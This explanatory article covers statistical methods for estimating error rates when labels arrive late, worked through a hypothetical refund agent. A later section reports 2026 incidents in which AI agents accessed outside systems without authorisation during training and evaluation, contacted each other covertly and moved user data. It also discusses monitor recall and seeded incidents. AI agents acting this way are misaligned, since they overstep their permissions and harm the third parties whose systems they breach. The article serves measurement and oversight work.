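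These are minimum figures. The shop has to estimate the growth factors from a few cohorts, which raises the ±10 to about ±11. Errors with a common cause, such as one faulty product description, widen the range further. If nothing has been recorded yet, the projection is zero whatever the growth factor, so rare incidents need a different method.

Mack derives a standard error without assuming a particular distribution and applies it to two real sets of insurance claims. In the first, the standard error for the newest year was 29% of the estimated amount still to come, which is similar to the shop's 32% (±7.7 on 24 errors still to come). In the second, which covered mortgage guarantees, claims typically grew elevenfold between the first year and the second, and the standard error for the newest year was 133% of the estimated amount still to come. When claims grow that much, a small difference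 in the first year's claims makes a large difference to the projection. The shop would have the same problem if it projected financial losses, since only 13% of a cohort's losses are known after one week.

The first table also suggests that multiplying exaggerates chance differences. Every cohort gained 12 errors in its second week, whether it had started with 14 or 19. Multiplying by 2.5 would have projected 35 errors for the cohort that started with 14, but it ended at 40.

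The Bornhuetter-Ferguson technique, another method from insurance, avoids this by adding the number of errors that usually arrive later to the number already recorded, instead of multiplying the recorded number. At the shop's usual rate, 24 errors arrive after the first week, so the estimate for a cohort with 14 recorded errors is 38. However, the estimate responds slowly to a real change in the error rate. If the agent's true rate rises to 6% and the first week brings 24 recorded errors, the chain ladder gives 60, but Bornhuetter-Ferguson gives only 48.

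### When the growth factors no longer apply

The chain ladder assumes that all cohorts grow by the same factors on average and develop independently of one another. According to Mack, a major change in how an insurer handles claims can violate the independence assumption, because it affects several cohorts at once.

The shop's new complaint button is a change of this kind. With the button, the shop records 24 errors in an ordinary cohort's first week instead of 16, and the old factors give a projection of 60, although the cohort contains only 40. A reviewer's holiday makes the projection too low. If half of the first week's labels are waiting in her queue, the newest cohort has 8 recorded errors and a projection of 20.

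The shop can look for such changes by calculating a separate growth factor for each cohort. For growth between the first and second weeks, the factors are 1.86, 1.63, 1.80 and 1.75, and the differences between them are well within chance variation. If the most recent factor for every age were unusually high or low, the likely cause would be a change in recording, since those factors all come from the same calendar week. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) includes a formal test for such calendar effects.

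Without a test like this, a narrow interval can mislead. Mack warns that the standard errors account for chance and for error in estimating the factors, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will differ from the past.

### Following individual cases

The chain ladder uses weekly totals. Methods from survival analysis, which was developed to study deaths and mechanical failures, use the age of each case, so they can combine cases with any length of follow-up. The best known is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, published in 1958. For each age, it calculates the share of cases still under observation that fail at that age. A case that is two weeks old counts only in the calculations for the first two weeks.

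For now, we treat every case without a recorded error as still open. Applied to the same five cohorts, the calculation is:

| Week of a case's life | Open cases at the start | Errors recorded that week | Share | Cases still without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5,000 | 80 | 1.60% | 98.4% |
| 2nd | 3,936 | 48 | 1.22% | 97.2% |
| 3rd | 2,916 | 18 | 0.62% | 96.6% |
| 4th | 1,932 | 8 | 0.41% | 96.2% |
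| 5th | 962 | 2 | 0.21% | 96.0% |

The second row starts with 3,936 cases because four cohorts have reached a second week and 64 of their 4,000 cases already had a recorded error. To get the last column, the shop multiplies together each week's share of cases that passed without an error, for example 98.4% × 98.78% = 97.2%. After five weeks, 96.0% of cases have no error, so the error rate is 4.0%.

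This rate covers all five weeks together, not the newest week alone. It assumes that young open cases will turn out as older cases did from the same age onward. A new release breaks this assumption. If the shop replaced its agent two weeks ago, the first two rows would include cases from both versions, while the last three would include only cases from the old one. The shop should then make a separate table for each version, although the new version's table will have only two rows.

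The Kaplan-Meier estimator also gives a wrong answer if a case can end in more than one way and the shop treats the other endings as missing data. By the end of the first week, the shop has labelled 16 of a cohort's 1,000 cases "wrong" and 320 "correct" or "cannot tell". Of the remaining 664 cases, 24 (3.6%) later prove wrong, which brings the total to 40, or 4.0% of the cohort. If the shop treats the 320 settled cases as missing data, the estimator applies the 3.6% rate to them too and gives an error rate of 5.2%.

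The cumulative incidence method avoids this by weighting each period's failure rate by the share of all cases still open:

error rate = 1.6% + 66.4% × 3.6% = 4.0%

The same method suits pull requests, since a merged request can no longer be rejected. The method still assumes that cases with incomplete follow-up resemble those the company has followed for longer.

### Separating whether a case fails from when

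The shop cannot use either calculation to identify which of its open cases are likely to be wrong. Online advertisers have a similar need to predict whether a click on an advertisement will lead to a purchase, called a conversion, which may happen weeks later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) uses one model to predict whether a conversion will ever happen and another to predict how long it will take.

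For refunds, let p be the probability that a case is wrong, and S(t) the share of errors that are still unrecorded at age t. A case can have no recorded error at that age either because it is correct or because its error hasn't come to light:

probability of no recorded error = (1 − p) + p·S(t)

The probability that an open case is wrong is therefore:

p·S(t) ÷ [(1 − p) + p·S(t)]

With p at 4% and 60% of errors still unrecorded after one week, the probability that a case with no recorded error is wrong is 0.024 ÷ 0.984, or 2.4%. After three weeks it is 0.6%. The model is more useful when p varies by case. Suppose 24% of refunds with unusual amounts are wrong. One with no recorded error after a week still has a 16% probability of being wrong, so it is a good candidate for an early review.

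The shop doesn't know which open cases are wrong, so it can't fit the two models separately. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) fit them together by repeating two steps. They calculate each open case's probability of conversion, then refit both models with those probabilities as weights. The Dawid-Skene method repeats similar steps for reviewers.

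Chapelle's model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution. For the shop, a constant share of the remaining errors would then be recorded each week. If that share were 40%, the shop would have recorded 64% of a cohort's errors after two weeks and 92% after five. It has actually recorded 70% and 100%. The model would therefore give a final figure of 43 errors for a mature cohort with 40 recorded.

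A quarterly audit would break the assumption more severely, because many labels would arrive in the same few days. Yoshikawa and Imai note that delays in advertising are also often not exponential, tend to follow a daily rhythm and vary from case to case. Their model learns the shape of the delay distribution from the data, and allows it to depend on the user and the advertisement.

A more flexible shape still requires mature cohorts. A cohort with 16 recorded errors after one week may contain 40 errors, of which the shop has found 40%, or 80, of which it has found 20%. Only longer follow-up can show which is true.

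### Weighting by the chance of having a label

A third approach gives recorded errors more weight to make up for those still missing. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) apply it to conversions in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*. The share of cases with a recorded conversion equals the share that will eventually convert multiplied by the chance that a conversion has already been recorded, so dividing the recorded share by that chance gives the eventual share.

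At one week, each recorded wrong refund has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. Each of the 984 other cases counts as 1 − 24 ÷ 984, or 0.976, of a success, because 24 of them are wrong. The weighted totals are correct, at 40 errors and 960 successes.

If every error has the same weight, this method is the same as the chain ladder. Its advantage is that the weight can depend on the type of error. Suppose the shop finds 80% of underpayments within a week, because customers notice them, but only 16% of overpayments.

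| | Underpayments | Overpayments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True errors, usual week | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Recorded after one week | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| True errors, different mix | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Recorded after one week, on average | 24 | 1.6 | 25.6 |

In the week with the different mix, applying a single factor of 2.5 gives an estimate of 64 errors. Weighting the two types of error separately gives 24 ÷ 0.8 + 1.6 ÷ 0.16, or 40. But each recorded overpayment then counts as 6.25 errors, so in a usual week the estimate's standard deviation rises from 10 to about 13.

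The method assumes that the chance of having a label depends only on features the shop has included, and that this chance is never zero. An error that only the quarterly audit can find breaks the second condition, because there are no labelled examples of it to weight until the audit takes place. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) raise a similar objection in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, which is that delayed conversions may be of a new kind, unlike any already on record. They instead train a model to estimate the probability that each unconverted click will still convert. The model learns from past delays, however, so its estimates can also be wrong for a new kind of case.

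### Results from online advertising

Most of the evidence on these case-level methods comes from advertising, and much of it from a public set of click records released by the advertising company Criteo. Yasui and colleagues found that about 30% of conversions in these records happened within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks. Advertising campaigns change constantly, so an advertiser that waited for every label would be working with old data.

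*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) used about 16 million of these clicks, with delays of up to 30 days. Gaikwad trained a simple classifier to predict conversions, using the labels available at the end of an observation window and treating the other clicks as unconverted. He compared its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the final labels. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen conversion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen click that didn't convert. With short windows, the first classifier's AUC was about 2 percentage points lower. Weighting by the chance of having a label closed part of the gap, and the gap disappeared with a 30-day window.

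Two points of AUC is a modest loss, but AUC is a poor guide to the error in a weekly rate. It measures only how well a classifier ranks clicks, so it would not change if the classifier underestimated every probability by half. Purchases after a click may also arrive in a very different pattern from complaints about an agent. The results therefore support the general approach, but the shop can't use them to predict how accurate its own projections will be.

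Gaikwad's simulations show more clearly why collecting more cases doesn't help. Labels for one class arrived six times as fast as labels for the other. Leaving out unlabelled cases, or treating them as negatives, kept the classifier's error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best possible, even with 6,400 cases. With weighting, the excess error fell towards zero. It fell faster with a method that also used the unlabelled cases, but that method was given the true delay distribution, which a company would have to estimate.

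Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) compared five ways of training models to predict clicks on video advertisements in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, and found that none was best everywhere. Chapelle's approach did best with a simple model on public data, but all the alternatives they proposed did better than it with a larger neural network on Twitter's own data. For a weekly error rate with a few dozen errors, the chain ladder is probably a better starting point, because an analyst can check every step by hand.

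### Correcting for delay and reviewer error together

So far, we have assumed that every recorded error is real and that reviewers find every error for which evidence exists. Suppose instead that the shop's reviewers examine all 1,000 cases after one week, with their usual sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%. By then, only 16 of the 40 wrong refunds have evidence that a reviewer could find.

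| | Cases | Share labelled "wrong" | "Wrong" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with evidence | 16 | 80% | 12.8 |
| Errors without evidence yet | 24 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Correct cases | 960 | 5% | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 62 |

The observed rate is 6.2%. The shop first corrects for reviewer error with the Rogan-Gladen formula and then divides by completeness:

(0.062 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 1.6%, and 1.6% ÷ 0.4 = 4.0%

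The reverse order gives a very different answer:

6.2% ÷ 0.4 = 15.5%, and (0.155 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 14.0%

Dividing first gives the wrong figure because it also multiplies the false alarms by 2.5. Reviewers have already examined all the correct cases, so only the count of real errors will grow with time.

The order of the two corrections depends on how the false alarms arise. False alarms from the system label that flags returning customers arrive gradually, because customers with unrelated questions also take time to come back. Suppose that half of all flags, true and false, arrive within a week, and the shop has flagged 2.5% of cases so far. It should first divide by 0.5 to get the final flag rate of 5.0%, then correct for the label's sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 97% to get the true rate of 4.0%.

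The calculation for human reviewers assumes that they treat an error without evidence like a correct case. But an experienced reviewer might notice that the agent skipped a check and label the case "wrong" before anyone knows whether the parcel arrived. If reviewers flagged 20% of the errors without evidence instead of 5%, the observed rate would be 6.6% and the corrected rate 5.2%. The shop can test the assumption by having reviewers label old cases using only the evidence that was available after one week.

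The combined correction is also very imprecise. If the shop has estimated sensitivity and specificity from 100 known failures and 100 known successes, the 95% margin on the 4.0% is about ±15 percentage points, mostly because the specificity is uncertain. A senior reviewer can recheck the 62 flagged cases in about ten hours. If she removes all the false alarms and keeps the real errors, about 13 cases remain. Dividing by the sensitivity and the completeness still gives about 4%, but the margin narrows to roughly ±2.2 points.

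### Early signals

While it waits for labels, the shop can watch signals it can measure immediately, such as how many customers ask to speak to a person. An early signal that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. A valid surrogate must predict the outcome in past cases, and cases with the same signal must also have the same chance of being wrong before and after the change the shop wants to judge.

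Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers ask for a person, and the agent gets 20 of those cases wrong, along with 20 of the other 900. Asking for a person is then a strong warning sign, with an error rate of 20% among customers who ask and about 2% among the rest. A new version of the agent has a friendlier tone, and only 50 of 1,000 customers ask. From the old error rates, the shop would expect about 31 errors. The agent still makes 40, because the friendlier tone reduced requests for a person but had no effect on payments.

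The shop can use past releases whose outcomes are now known to check whether changes in a signal were followed by corresponding changes in the error rate. This check can rule out a bad surrogate, but passing it on a few releases is only weak evidence that a signal is reliable, because the next release may change something the earlier ones didn't.

Monitoring the inputs has a similar limit, as Solozobov shows in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. He took 590,540 online purchases, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, and trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days. For the next five 30-day periods, he monitored the input data, the distribution of the model's scores and the model's uncertainty, and combined the three measures into an overall score. He then altered the data in three ways.

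| Alteration | Periods in which the score clearly changed |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Labels changed, inputs left alone | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, he relabelled so many frauds as legitimate that the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the final period. The signals were necessarily the same as for the unaltered data, because he calculated them all from the inputs and a model he had not retrained. The test therefore demonstrates a logical limit of these signals, but doesn't measure how often outcomes change without a change in the inputs.

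The two perfect results are also less impressive than they look, because Solozobov compared each altered period with the same period before the alteration, which no company can do with live data. The overall score also fell steadily in the unaltered data, partly because it drops as the latest labels get older. An alarm set at a fixed score would therefore go off even if neither the inputs nor the outcomes had changed.

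A sudden increase in requests about electronics would show up in the refund agent's inputs, but a new returns policy might not. Customers could keep sending the same requests after the policy changed the right answer to many of them, so every input measure would look normal even if the agent still applied the old policy.

It is better to use the waiting period to obtain some of the late evidence early. The shop could choose 200 of the newest cases at random, phone the customers and have the warehouse search for the parcels. This costs more than an ordinary review, and some outcomes will remain unknown because a parcel is still in transit. But the check can reveal a new kind of error without relying on past delays.

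Gaikwad simulated a budget for such early labels. Classifiers improved most when the extra labels went to cases that were both hard to predict and likely to stay unlabelled for a long time. The shop could favour the same cases when it estimates an error rate, provided it weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

### Testing the estimates on past weeks

Before the shop relies on any of these methods, it should test how well the method would have worked in the past. Such a backtest has four steps:

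1. Choose a past as-of date and remove every case and label that the shop recorded after it.
2. Calculate the growth factors from the remaining records only.
3. Estimate the final count of each cohort that was still young on that date.
4. Compare the estimates with the counts those cohorts have since reached, and repeat for other dates.

Yasui and colleagues reconstruct past data in the same way, but use it to learn how likely it is that a conversion has been recorded. They pretend that data collection ended earlier than it did and label each conversion by whether it happened before or after the pretended end date.

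Wang and colleagues also use this method, and note that it misses conversions that happen after the real end of the data. The shop would have the same problem if it went back only two weeks. A cohort that was one week old then is three weeks old now and has 34 of its 40 errors recorded, so a correct projection of 40 would look 6 too high. The shop must therefore go back at least four weeks, so that every cohort it tests has matured.

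The next table gives invented results for eight mature weeks, each estimated when it was one week old. We assume the growth factor was 2.5 each time and the usual number of later errors was 24.

| Week | Recorded after one week | Chain ladder (× 2.5) | Bornhuetter-Ferguson (+ 24) | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 45 | 42 | 41 |
| B | 12 | 30 | 36 | 38 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| D | 16 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
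| E | 14 | 35 | 38 | 43 |
| F | 22 | 55 | 46 | 46 |
| G | 14 | 35 | 38 | 36 |
| H | 16 | 40 | 40 | 47 |

The shop can compare the methods by their root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimates and the final counts. This error is 25 for the uncorrected counts, 6.3 for the chain ladder and 3.4 for the Bornhuetter-Ferguson technique. The chain ladder shows no consistent bias, since its estimates average 41.25 and the final counts average 41.5.

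The shop should also test the simplest forecast, 40 errors every week. It is typically off by 4.2 here, so it beats the chain ladder. This is expected when the agent's error rate is stable, because the chain ladder multiplies chance differences that don't affect the constant forecast. But if the true rate rose to 6%, the constant forecast would still be 40 errors, while the chain ladder would give the correct 60 on average. The backtest should therefore include weeks in which the true error rate changed, if the shop has any.

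It should also check the intervals. With a standard deviation of 7.7, a 95% interval is about ±15 errors, and all eight final counts fall within 15 of the chain ladder's estimate. But eight weeks are too few to confirm the interval, because one that contained the final count only 80% of the time would still contain all eight about one time in six.

A backtest requires the date of each label and a record of every later change. If the database stores only the latest label, a refund that a reviewer first labelled "correct" and later changed to "wrong" will appear to have been "wrong" from the start, and the reconstructed report will be more accurate than the real one was. A supplier that relabels old conversations, as Zendesk did, causes the same problem unless the customer has its own copies of the earlier labels. Even with perfect records, a backtest can't reveal errors that nobody ever reports.

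## Counting rare safety incidents that are found late

Growth factors work for the shop's wrong refunds because it records about 40 a week, but they fail for much rarer errors, such as payments to strangers. If the shop has recorded none so far, the projection is zero whatever the growth factor. Even when it has recorded one, it has only three or four earlier cases, which are too few to calculate a growth factor from.

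Severe incidents also come to light irregularly. They can go unnoticed in old logs until somebody searches the logs and finds several, of different ages, in the same week. This happened at AI companies in 2026.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the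 Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. He said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

OpenAI was searching its old records because of a different incident. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, an alert at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July.

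In mid-August, the review that followed found activity at four Australian government bodies (Anews, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the activity took place in June, during internal training and evaluation. On 29 September, the company discovered another case from June, at a New South Wales government website. It made that case public on 2 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

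Outsiders found some incidents too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents that two external testing partners had identified. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) later reported that independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. A few days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported further cases.

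Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe another batch of incidents, which OpenAI published on 16 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of these, an unauthorised file upload, to October 2025 and another to April 2026. What appears to be the October upload was discovered on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

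Like OpenAI, Anthropic reported late. Its disclosure of 30 July concerned misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Jose and Thomas write that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

The table lists the incidents for which at least the month of the action is known. Dates are in 2026 unless stated otherwise.

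| Incident | Setting | Happened | Company noticed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file upload | Evaluation | October 2025 | 25 May | 16 September |
| OpenAI: upload of shared files | Training or evaluation | April | By 16 September | 16 September |
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | Evaluation | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: unauthorised contact between agents | Training | From 12 May | Signs in late May, significance clear only in July | By 26 August |
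| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Training or evaluation | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public |
| OpenAI: three other Australian government bodies | Training or evaluation | June | Mid-August | 28 September |
| OpenAI: New South Wales website | Training or evaluation | June | 29 September | 2 October |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Cybersecurity evaluation | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

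All of these incidents happened in tests or training, sometimes with weaker safeguards than customers' versions have, so they can't give an incident rate for agents in ordinary use. But testing and training aren't always separate from ordinary use. Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity* reports at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from ChatGPT users' activity and transferred it elsewhere.

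The time from the action to its discovery was about 6 days for Hugging Face, 54 days for Medicare, three to four months for New South Wales and seven to eight months for the October upload. Two of the four incidents were found within 60 days, so an estimate based on these delays alone would put completeness at that age at 50%. But the 95% interval for that estimate is about 7% to 93%, so the growth factor could be anything from 1.1 to 15. Even this range is too optimistic because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

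### One quarter's count, read on five dates

The table below shows how many incidents from April to June the public knew about on each of five dates. It counts Anthropic's disclosure as one incident and each Australian body as a separate incident.

| As-of date | Known incidents from April to June |
|---|---|
| 15 July | 0 |
| 31 July | 1 |
| 31 August | 2 |
| 30 September | 7 |
| 7 October | 8 |

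In mid-July, the count for the quarter was zero, and multiplying it by any growth factor would still have given zero, not the eight incidents counted by October. The count also depends on what we treat as one incident. If we count the five Australian bodies as one because the same review found most of them, the October count falls from eight to four.

The count will probably rise further. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had alerted "dozens" of institutions and that its review would take months. About a week later, it had alerted over 100, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. Many of these notices may concern minor events, since OpenAI described most of the cases it had identified so far as low severity.

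Later evidence can also change how serious a known incident looks. In its 10 September email, OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and the agency initially rated the impact as "low". Anews reports that by the end of the month OpenAI was saying the model had accessed credentials, though still not individual patient records. Old severity grades should therefore be kept alongside new ones, under the same rule as other labels.

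### More incidents or more searching

A chart of these incidents by disclosure date would show a surge between July and September, although most of them happened between April and June. Of the ten in the table, counting the Australian bodies separately, one happened before April, eight between April and June, and one in July. Companies disclosed none between April and June, nine between July and September, and one in October.

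Dating incidents by when the agent acted removes that error but not the effect of uneven searching. OpenAI says it is "working back through the records month by month", starting from the time of the Hugging Face incident. Until it finishes, March may show fewer incidents than June only because March has been searched less thoroughly. The oldest months can therefore have the least complete counts, whereas with refunds the newest weeks do.

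The remedy is to publish the number of runs searched alongside the number of incidents found. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs in each of two quarters. The company searches a random 100,000 runs from the first quarter and finds 2 incidents, then searches a random 500,000 from the second and finds 10. The count has risen fivefold, but the rate is 2 per 100,000 searched runs in both quarters. The company couldn't compare the rates this way if it had searched the most suspicious runs first.

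Better search tools also raise the count. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall (sensitivity). Running the new monitor on the older logs as well makes the old and new counts comparable, as it does with a new version of a model judge.

OpenAI did something close to this for a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Using its monitors retrospectively, it found that probing of forbidden areas and unauthorised communication both became more frequent as the run went on. This is much stronger evidence of a real rise than a growing number of disclosures. The measured rise could still be somewhat exaggerated, because a monitor designed around the July incident might miss earlier forms of the same behaviour.

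Companies can also change what they count. The disclosure rules OpenAI announced on 16 September cover incidents even if they caused no harm and are not part of a wider pattern, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* explains. OpenAI also says it errs on the side of notification when an agent's activity exposes a possible security weakness. Both policies will increase the number of reports even if agents' behaviour stays the same. OpenAI warned that its six reports did not indicate how common such behaviour was.

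A search has to end eventually, if only because of its cost. OpenAI's search covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. When a company stops looking, it finds few new cases from old months, so the count levels off even if many incidents remain in the logs.

### What a count of zero rules out

On 6 October, Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The value of such a result depends on how many runs the company reviewed and what share of real incidents the review would have caught.

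We begin with a search that catches everything. Let p be the probability that a run contains an incident, and n the number of independent runs. The probability of finding no incident is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when np = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

Suppose the shop has recorded no payment to a stranger in 10,000 runs. The upper limit on the rate of such payments is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. At 1,000 runs a week, the agent could still be making one about every three weeks.

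If only a share F of incidents would have come to light by now, the probability of recording one in any run is p·F instead of p. The limit becomes:

upper limit = 3 ÷ (n·F)

If F is 30%, the 10,000 runs count as only 3,000, and the upper limit on the incident rate rises from 0.03% to 0.1%. At that rate, the agent could be making one payment to a stranger every week.

When the runs differ in age, the shop should multiply the number of runs in each cohort by that cohort's F and add the results. Suppose 5,000 older runs have an F of 50% and 5,000 recent ones have an F of 10%. Together they count as 2,500 + 500 = 3,000 runs, so the limit is again 0.1%. Another week with 1,000 new runs and no incident, also at an F of 10%, adds only 100 to that total. An agent that has just started handling far more cases can therefore have many runs with no known incident and still provide little evidence that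 its incident rate is low.

If the shop later finds one old incident, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. With 3,000 effective runs, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The runs also have to be independent. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately influenced one another through shared systems. If the 10,000 runs belong to 50 tests and the agents in each test can affect one another, the cautious choice is to set n to 50. Zero incidents then gives an upper limit of about 6% on the incident rate per test, even if every incident would have been found.

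The limit applies only to the kind of run the company searched. Ten thousand refunds of ordinary size are little evidence of how an agent would handle an attempted fraud, and a clean record with customers doesn't show what the same model would do in a test with fewer safeguards.

### Estimating F with seeded incidents

The shop has too few payments to strangers to calculate F from mature cohorts, so it has to test its detection directly. It can do this with seeded incidents, which are invented records that it places among its real ones to see whether its ordinary checks find them.

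Suppose the shop writes 20 fake logs in which the agent pays a stranger. One employee keeps a private list of the fakes to remove them from the statistics. The reviewers and the monitoring software treat them like any other runs. After 90 days, they have found 6 of the 20, so the estimate of F at 90 days is 30%.

| Seeded incidents | Found | 95% interval for F | Upper limit for zero incidents in 10,000 runs |
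|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% | 0.06% to 0.2% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The shop should publish the higher limit, which is 0.2% with 20 seeds. Its confidence in that figure is at least 92.5%, because there is a 5% risk that chance kept real incidents out of the sample and a 2.5% risk that F is below its interval. If the checks had found none of the 20 seeds, F could be zero and there would be no upper limit.

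A seed should count as found only once somebody has entered it in the incident record. In late May, one internal team at OpenAI saw signs of unauthorised internet access and messages between agents, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were. If the signs had come from a seed, a test that counted a seed as found once anyone had seen signs of it would have recorded a success.

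The main weakness of seeding is that people can only invent incidents they have thought of. If the shop models its seeds on past cases and has also tuned its monitor on them, the test will overestimate F. The shop should have somebody outside the monitoring team write the seeds and should report results separately for each type of incident. A seeded log also can't test detection that depends on a real victim, such as a customer who notices missing money.

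Two separate searches of the same records give another estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose the shop's own staff find 8 incidents and an outside auditor finds 6, including 4 that the staff also found. The staff found two thirds of the auditor's incidents, which suggests that their 8 are about two thirds of a total of 12. The two searches found 10 different incidents, so about 2 remain unfound. This calculation assumes that an incident found by one team is no easier for the other to find than any other incident. Both teams will tend to find the obvious cases, so the true total is probably higher than 12. The estimate is also very imprecise with numbers this small.

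### When the reporting deadline starts to run

Laws that require companies to report serious incidents usually start the reporting deadline when the company learns of the incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works this way. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will too once the duties for high-risk systems apply, as will New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect in January 2027.

The last column of the table illustrates the deadlines with the Medicare breach, assuming that OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August. The breach would probably not have been reportable under any of the three laws, since their definitions centre on much more serious harm.

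| Law | Start of the deadline | Time allowed | Latest report on the Medicare dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 27 August |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August |
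| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | 15 August |

OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. A 15-day deadline would have cut this to 69 days, and a 72-hour deadline to 57. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know about the breach. A deadline would have made almost no difference for the New South Wales website, because the company took about three months or more to discover that case and then informed the state government after a 48-hour review.

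Deadlines would matter more for incidents that a company knows about but doesn't publish. OpenAI found the October upload on 25 May and disclosed it on 16 September, 114 days later. Its new voluntary targets are six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties, such as a breach of a government website, can take longer. The targets apply only after somebody at OpenAI notices and flags a case.

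People can disagree about when a company became aware of an incident. OpenAI could have dated its awareness of the unauthorised contact between agents to late May, when a team saw the first signs, or to 19 July, nearly eight weeks later, when the investigation began. Some incidents also don't clearly fit the legal categories. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki incident isn't clearly either.

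A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also discourages the company from searching its logs, because it doesn't have to report incidents it hasn't found. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep logs for a fixed time and search them on a fixed schedule. If a company had to search every log within 90 days and report each incident within 15 days of finding it, the delay would be at most 105 days for incidents the search catches. The schedule wouldn't limit the delay for incidents the search misses, so the company would also need to publish its estimate of F.

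## Publishing figures that will be revised

Suppose the shop's operations team reads the label records on 19 April and puts this line in its weekly report:

> Refund errors fell to 1.6% last week, from 4.0% in mid-March.

Both counts are accurate, but the March cases are five weeks old and the newest ones only one, and the line doesn't mention this.

### What belongs beside a rate

The corrected report gives readers what they need to judge the figure.

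| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period of action | Cases handled 6–12 April 2026 |
| As-of date | 19 April 2026, one week after the period ended |
| Recorded so far | 16 wrong refunds in 1,000 cases |
| Share labelled | 336 of 1,000 (34%): 300 correct, 16 wrong, 20 cannot tell |
| Label specification | Quality figure, version 1.1 |
| Number reviewed, and by whom | 200 cases by Ana and Ben, 136 by a program that matches bank and warehouse records (version 3) |
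| Estimated final rate | 4.0%, 95% interval 2% to 6%, allowing for chance only |
| Latest mature week | 9–15 March: 40 wrong in 1,000, or 4.0%, 95% interval 3.0% to 5.4% |

Most people will repeat only one line of what the team publishes, so the team should write that line itself: "We estimate that 4% of refunds handled on 6–12 April were wrong (2% to 6%, as of 19 April), about the same as in mid-March."

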